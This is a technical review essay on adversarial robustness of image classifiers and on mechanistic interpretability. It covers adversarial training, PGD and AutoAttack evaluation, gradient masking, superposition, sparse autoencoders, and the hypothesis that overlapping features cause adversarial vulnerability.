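# Interpretability of deep neural networks and the design choices behind their adversarial robustness

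## Adversarial examples, design choices and what an explanation would have to show

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable values, which a training algorithm sets by working through examples. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns networks that classify images, taking pixel values as input and producing a label such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong label. Some networks resist such changes much better than others, partly because of their design and training. Researchers know a fair amount about which networks are more robust, but much less about why.

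*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a network as a composition of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the output of earlier layers. A simple layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies an activation function φ to each number, so that z_t = φ(W_t z_{t−1} + b_t). A common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus added constants. The width of a layer is how many numbers it outputs (in an image network, how many filters it applies), and the depth of the network is how many layers it has. Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale these numbers to a standard mean and spread. The last layer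 produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

The entries of the matrices W_t and the constants b_t are the weights. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. People choose the design parameters, which include the depth, width, activation function and normalization. They also include the training recipe, such as which data to use, how many passes to make over it and how much weight decay (a pull of every weight toward zero) to apply. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from WideResNet-34-10, a network that appears throughout the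 literature on defences. Its main body has three stages of five blocks each, with two layers per block, at ten times the base width. These few design choices leave more than 40 million weights to be set by training.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example for an image x with the correct label y is a changed image x + δ that looks much the same to a person but that the network labels as something other than y. The size of the change δ, measured by a norm, has to stay within a perturbation budget ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

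The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole level from 0 to 255, so the usual L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full eight levels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget on the same photographs is only 0.5, though the attacker may concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

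Random changes of this size have almost no effect on a network's predictions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that random noise must have very large variance to fool most networks, because the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label switches) is far from a typical image in most directions. The boundary is very close in a few directions, and an attack is a search for one of them.

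Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. In practice, researchers report the share it labels correctly under a specified attack, and the gap between these two quantities causes much of the trouble described below. Researchers can also measure robustness without a budget, as the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which makes robustness a property of the network alone.

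Many proposed explanations involve the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, where f(x) is the vector of logits. A small L limits what any attacker can do. If both norms are L2, a perturbation of norm at most ε cannot change a prediction when the gap between its two highest logits exceeds √2·L·ε. A large L proves less because it describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any photograph.

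### Training against an attack

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

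Here θ stands for all the weights, and the expectation averages over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change to each image, given the current weights. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights for which even that change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

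$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign keeps the direction and discards the size. This is the best use of an L∞ budget when the loss is close to linear, a fact that also underlies one well-known derivation of why networks are vulnerable. The step size α is typically 2/255, or two levels. The projection Π then moves any value more than eight levels from the original back to the eight-level limit. If a pixel value starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive, four steps bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. In practice the attack starts from a random point inside the budget.

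For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on each training image and then updated the weights on the perturbed image. By Danskin's theorem, this update also lowers the min-max objective, but the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for networks with ReLUs, so the case for the method rests on the steady fall in adversarial loss during training. The network's accuracy on clean images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate.

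### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

That 45.8% depends on the attack, since the same network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step and 50.0% against seven. When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. True robust accuracy is therefore at most the measured figure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

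The bound becomes badly loose when the gradient stops being a useful guide, which is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that a truly robust network has its decision boundary further from the data, whereas masking leaves the boundary in place and makes the gradient point away from it. Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence can cause masking. It may contain an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness so that each gradient differs from the last, or run such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and seven relied on one of these effects. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

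The scale of the logits can also cause masking. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change any predicted label, but it moves p_y so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left the model with 79.67% robust accuracy, but its true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%.

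Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct logit and its rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so the scale of the logits cancels out. When it targets a particular wrong class, it uses a slightly modified form of this loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the output scores, not gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models. The difference was more than 10 percentage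 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Mądry and colleagues' network held up well, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

Those results made AutoAttack the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) reached 75.28% by adding an operation to an already adversarially trained network. The previous record was 73.71%.

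Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues keep it dependable by excluding from the leaderboard networks whose gradients are zero, networks with random components and networks that run an optimization inside each prediction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that falls outside those limits. It adds noise to its input and combines predictions from several layers, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then replaced the combining rule with a plain average, attacked that version using gradients averaged over many random draws, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. Robust accuracy fell to about 11% on a sample of 100 images. A bug in an earlier version of the same evaluation had let perturbations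 grow to ten times the allowed size.

No test certifies that a defence is free of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack succeeding more often than a many-step one, or a larger perturbation budget failing to make attacks more successful. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that there was no masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not enough to prove this.

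### From design choice to measured robustness

A design choice reaches a robustness figure through a chain:

design choice → training → learned function → measured robustness

Measured robustness can mislead about the effect of a design choice in two ways. First, training is partly random, so the same choices can produce very different functions. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that needs little compute but, without an added safeguard, kept its robustness in only about half of all runs. Second, a choice can change how well an attack works without moving the decision boundary. For this reason, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which studies activation functions, relies on AutoAttack. A new activation function changes the gradients that a weaker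 attack would follow.

Confounding is another problem, since networks that differ in one design choice usually differ in others. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are on average 12.01 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, but 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Roughly a third of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore came from comparing different architectures.

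An explanation of how a design choice affects robustness must identify the internal change that the choice causes and show that this change alters robustness. Candidates include a larger Lipschitz constant and superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Finding that networks with some design parameter score higher on robustness does not show how the parameter affects it, however many networks the comparison includes, though the finding may still be useful when building a network.

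Huang and colleagues found that removing blocks from the last stage of WideResNet-34-10 raised its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They proposed that this happens because wider and deeper networks have larger Lipschitz constants, and they offer a theorem and measurements for the claim about the constants. This evidence supports the link between the design choice and the internal change. Testing the link between that change and robustness requires a different experiment, which would lower the Lipschitz constant by other means, keep the architecture fixed and check whether robustness rises by about as much. Researchers have tried to constrain the constant directly during training, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that those methods have theoretical and experimental limitations.

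Researchers can easily pick the wrong internal property to explain robustness. Many robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to a person, so an attack aimed at "cat" adds cat-like features to the image. The defence that Zhang and colleagues broke also had such gradients, but very little robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports a similar mismatch in a small experiment that used a deliberately simple network to limit confounding. The loss curves during an attack and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked much alike in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

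Experiments that isolate an internal change are hard to run on a full-sized network, so some researchers instead study proxy models, which are simpler models whose behaviour they can derive or read. A result about a proxy model explains a deep network only to the extent that the same internal change occurs in both.

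## Why the inside of a trained network is hard to read

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print every weight and, for a given image, every number that each layer computes. It is harder to explain what those numbers represent and how they produce the answer, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what", a simple algorithm that tracks the network's computation, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. In the paper's example of recognizing rectangles, some parts of a network might detect edges, others right angles, and a last part would check that there are four right angles.

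With explanations like this, a researcher could train two networks that differ in one design parameter and read both to see how they differ inside. Several obstacles make this hard, though some researchers now think the best-known one is smaller than it looked. Much of the evidence comes from language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and less comes from image classifiers.

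### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious unit to read is the neuron, a single number in a layer's output after the activation function. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude language models, cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A reader can't tell from its activity alone which of the two is in the picture.

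The usual explanation is superposition. On this account each feature, such as a floppy ear or a car wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and there are more features than dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to watch this happen:

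$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here x is a list of n made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and its column W_i is the direction that represents feature i. The second equation computes x′, an estimate of x, from h. Training minimizes the weighted squared error Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

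In one experiment the model had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were almost always active, the model gave the five most important a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the model began to keep extra ones by letting their directions overlap. At first it stored features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU did not overlap features at any sparsity.

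*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a case with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently active with probability p. Store them as h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. Without the ReLU, the second reading would be −1. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the features cancel and both readings are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an average error of p. With p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 if the features share the dimension and 0.1 if they don't, and sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. Without the ReLU, the best linear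 readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

The same trade-off applies to the larger models. When features are sparse, nearly every input has at most one active feature, and the ReLU removes any negative overlap with the others. A negative value of b also removes small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signal. With five equally important features in two dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Each of the two numbers in h then responds to at least four of the five features, so neither can be interpreted on its own, even though the arrangement as a whole is simple. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and probably partly specific to the toy model.

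However, a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition. If two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues also describe models that have room for every feature, but where random initialization puts several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

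### Features that nobody can list in advance

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy model, so they could look up the direction of each. For a trained network a researcher has only the activations h and must estimate both the features and their directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the standard form:

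$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The encoder turns h into a longer list z, which measures how strongly each dictionary entry is present. The decoder reconstructs h by adding up the columns of W_dec, the dictionary's directions, weighted by z. The first term of the loss is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of z, so training favours solutions in which most entries are zero. If the method works, each column is a feature of the network, and a person can learn what it means from the inputs that activate it.

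The SAE's output depends heavily on its settings. Suppose h contains one feature with strength a, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE understates each feature's strength by 0.1 and outputs zero for features weaker than 0.1. A smaller λ reduces these errors but allows more entries to be active at once, which makes each activation harder to read.

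Dictionary size matters for a related reason. Suppose a network represents "brown" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions, and both are present with strength 1. A dictionary with only those two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an extra entry for "brown dog", pointing halfway between them, can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with the extra entry, even though the network has no separate feature for "brown dog". Shi and colleagues list the splitting of one feature into several entries among the documented failures of SAEs. No one knows the right dictionary size in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a single middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

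The training data also shape the dictionary. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes trying several dataset combinations for an SAE on the language model Llama-3-8B and choosing a collection of chat conversations, which produced the most effective features for chat applications. This dependence complicates the study of robustness, because training on ordinary photographs does not expose an SAE to the activations that an attack produces.

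With no list of true features to check against, researchers judge an SAE by indirect tests, such as whether a description in words predicts when an entry is active. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions near their random starting points. These SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score on those tests is poor evidence that the dictionary's directions belong to the network.

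### Features that are not lines, and computation spread over layers

Both the toy model and the SAE assume that a feature is one direction and that its strength is a position along it. Some features don't fit this assumption. An angle, for example, returns to its starting value after a full turn, which a position on a line cannot do. Shi and colleagues cite measurements from language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions. A 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, describes features with several dimensions as a smaller concern, since most methods could adapt to them. The larger concern is that features may not combine by addition, in which case researchers would have to rebuild most current methods from scratch.

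Even a complete list of features would describe each layer separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that behaviour often arises from components that interact across layers, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a task together. Circuits can also share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, using fewer neurons than inputs. Several neurons worked together on each output. Some also raised unrelated outputs, which other neurons lowered again, so no neuron's effect could be understood without the others.

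Researchers have misread networks far smaller than any image classifier, in one case despite knowing the inputs, the intended function and every weight. Shi and colleagues recount that case, a dispute over a network with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that the 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that a fixed random matrix in the set-up had mixed the inputs into the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

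Reading the weights directly does not avoid the problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features in different layers communicate through a channel with fewer dimensions than there are features. A strong connection can link two features that are never active together on real data, only because their directions overlap in the channel. These "interference weights" look like part of the network's method, but they are useless or harmful to it. To find out which connections matter, a researcher has to run the network on data, and the answer may not hold for other data.

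### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if a researcher overcomes these difficulties and finds an algorithm that matches the network, other algorithms may match it too. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. They borrowed identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value of its parameters, and asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation.

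One of their examples is XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. It can easily be built in more than one way, for instance as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly, then followed the field's two main strategies.

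The first strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. Many different circuits had zero error, and each could be interpreted in several ways in terms of logic gates.

In the second strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. The researcher changes a variable inside the algorithm, makes the matching change to the neurons, and checks whether both give the same output. A score of 1 means that they agree on every change. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each scored 1 at several places in the network.

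A defender of these methods could argue that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and such an explanation is enough for many purposes. It is less adequate for identifying which internal change a design choice caused, because two explanations that fit equally well can imply different changes. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to large networks. There are many more places to look for explanations in a large network, but its tasks are richer than XOR and might rule out more of the candidates.

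### Typical inputs and worst cases

Nearly all of these methods measure how well an explanation performs on average. An SAE minimizes average reconstruction error over its training inputs, and circuit error is averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Robust accuracy depends on the worst input within a perturbation budget, and an average can almost completely hide the error on that input.

If the two features that share one dimension are each active 1% of the time, the ReLU readout recovers about 99% of the variance of both. It fails only when both are active, on one input in 10,000, but an attacker needs only one such input. Shi and colleagues give a more extreme case, with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The readout is exact whenever a single feature is active, at any strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from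 one with no active features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the general point that interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be large in the worst case.

Guarantees for every input exist, but they need much wider layers. Let k be the largest number of features that can be active at once. According to a result that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every such combination to within a fixed error needs a width that grows nearly as k², so doubling k requires roughly four times the width. A decoder that solves an optimization problem for each input can work with a width roughly proportional to k, but this is guaranteed only if the feature directions meet certain conditions, which someone would have to check for each trained network.

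### The 2026 case for readable neurons

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest case. Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped establish the older view in 2019 by finding, with Chris Olah, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

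The main experiment also used InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If this result holds up, a handful of design choices, rather than superposition, made the original neurons hard to interpret.

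Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as a single job that broadened, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

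Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage done by switching the neuron off.

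The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) accepts the method but questions what it shows. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models, the share of neurons kept falls as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons kept rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues used has a group of neurons that is always on, which they left untouched. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would need hundreds of thousands of labels.

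Other work also supports the neuron view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

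They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, which averages many gradients to estimate which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those gradients are very noisy and that a corrected version of the J-lens gives more reliable readings, so the 1% figure may change as the tool improves.

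In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This work makes the first obstacle look considerably smaller, at least in recent models, and offers a way to do without SAEs for some purposes. It does much less to address the other obstacles. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when they fire very strongly, which is also when their descriptions are most precise. An adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixel values by a few levels each, and its effect could build up through many weak activations, which these methods describe worst or set to zero. Researchers may also be putting less effort into full readings of networks. Lindsey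 (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose networks completely toward work with more immediate uses in safety.

### Whether adversarial training makes networks easier to read

Researchers have often remarked that adversarially trained networks seem easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Bereska and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues (2019), among others, as evidence that these networks have more interpretable features, and further work as evidence that the features transfer better to new tasks and agree better with human perception. The reverse also seems to hold, since some techniques that make networks more interpretable, such as a training penalty on large input gradients, also improve robustness.

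In much of this work, "easier" to read has a narrow meaning. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image until a network's internal representation of it matched that of a second image. The result looked like the second image to a person when the network was adversarially trained, but generally not when the network was an ordinary one. This kind of test can show whether images a network treats as alike also look alike to people, but it does not identify the network's features or the steps it takes to reach an answer.

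Gradient maps are another common piece of evidence. A gradient map colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the loss. For ordinary networks it tends to look like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it often traces the object. A short calculation suggests why. For a small budget ε, the worst loss an L∞ attacker can cause is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1$$

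where the last term adds up the sizes of the gradient over all the pixel values. Adversarial training therefore penalizes sensitivity to every pixel, and sensitivity tends to survive only where it helps with the label, which is mostly on the object. A clean gradient map is thus close to a direct result of the training objective, and says little about the layers in between.

Researchers score how similar two networks' representations are by comparing their activations on the same inputs, but a high score between two robust networks may not mean that they have learned the same thing. Shi and colleagues review an analysis showing that several standard scores depend on how the feature directions overlap. Two networks with identical features, arranged differently, can score as less similar than two networks that share only some of their features. If adversarial training changes the overlaps, the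 scores can change even when the features stay the same.

SAEs come closer to measuring whether the inside is readable, but the results are mixed. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the image classifier ResNet18 more accurately at the same sparsity, though nobody has ruled out other reasons for the difference. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to estimate how many features a layer represents in several types of network trained on three image datasets. Adversarial training increased that number on simple tasks in networks with capacity to spare, but reduced it on harder tasks or in smaller networks. An adversarially trained network may therefore have clearer gradient maps than an ordinary one and still contain more features to interpret.

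## Overlapping features as a cause of vulnerability

Features in superposition interfere with one another, but the errors are usually small because ordinary inputs activate few features at once. According to the superposition-vulnerability hypothesis, an adversarial attack works by making many of these small errors add up. Elhage and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022 but were "hesitant to speculate" about how much it explains in practice, because other good theories of adversarial examples do not involve superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis of Goodfire suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

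### How small overlaps add up

In the toy model of superposition, W_i is the direction of feature i. Suppose an attacker changes the feature values by δ, with an L2 length of at most ε. Before the ReLU, the reading of a target feature t then changes by

$$\Delta_t=\sum_i (W_t\cdot W_i)\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (W_t\cdot W_i)^2}$$

The attacker gets the largest change by pushing each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target.

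For example, suppose 100 features have directions at right angles to one another, each overlapping the target feature's direction by 0.1, and all directions have length 1. If the attacker uses a perturbation of length ε to change only one of these features, the target's reading moves by 0.1ε. If the attacker instead changes all 100 by 0.1ε each, the perturbation still has length ε. Each change moves the reading by only 0.01ε, but together they move it by 1.0ε, even though the target feature itself has not changed. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel and the reading would typically move by only about 0.1ε. This fits the finding that random noise rarely fools a network.

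If the toy model's bias is −0.3, the output stays at zero until the interference exceeds 0.3. An attack through one feature needs a budget above 3 to pass this threshold, but an attack through all 100 features needs only a budget above 0.3.

An attacker can change a feature's reading more when more features share the same number of dimensions. When n directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all n features, including itself, add up to n/m. The largest possible change in its reading is therefore ε√(n/m), which is ε without superposition and about 2.2ε with 100 features in 20 dimensions. A factor of 2.2 is modest, given how small the perturbations that fool image classifiers are, so the hypothesis probably holds only if the effect builds up over many layers. Gorton and Lewis argue that it does, because features wrongly activated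 in one layer can interfere with more features in the next. They do not estimate the size of the accumulated effect.

They also argue that superposition would explain several other facts about adversarial examples. Perturbations would look like noise because they combine many unrelated features. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy on clean images because a network with less overlap has room for fewer features. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the facts were known, so experiments that directly change superposition or robustness are better evidence.

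### Toy models that reconstruct their input

Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. (Their printed formula divides by n, which is also their symbol for the number of features, but calculating features per dimension requires dividing by the 20 hidden units.) Each learned feature's column in W has a length of about 1, so a model that represents 60 features scores about 3.

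They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, with each feature active on between 10% and 100% of inputs. They attacked the models by adding a little noise and then taking one gradient step, with a budget of 10% of the average input norm. Under this attack, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but there was an unexplained dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also used the method of Elhage and colleagues, which calculates the best attack on each output directly from W, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

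Sparsity is a possible confounder because it changes both the amount of superposition and the inputs the attacker starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken their result, since sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where they block the gradient. In their second experiment, they avoided the problem by comparing models at the same sparsity. They trained new models with equal weight on clean and adversarial inputs, which had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

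The robust models were often more robust than their superposition level would predict, so the number of features per dimension cannot be the whole explanation. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others. The experiment also does not show whether lower superposition made the models robust or was only a side effect of the training that made them robust.

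In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) uses a toy model of the same size to study why adversarial training has this effect. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained models represented fewer features than the ordinary ones. Elimadi then gave 30 features large values and 70 features small ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features described by Ilyas et al. (2019), which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

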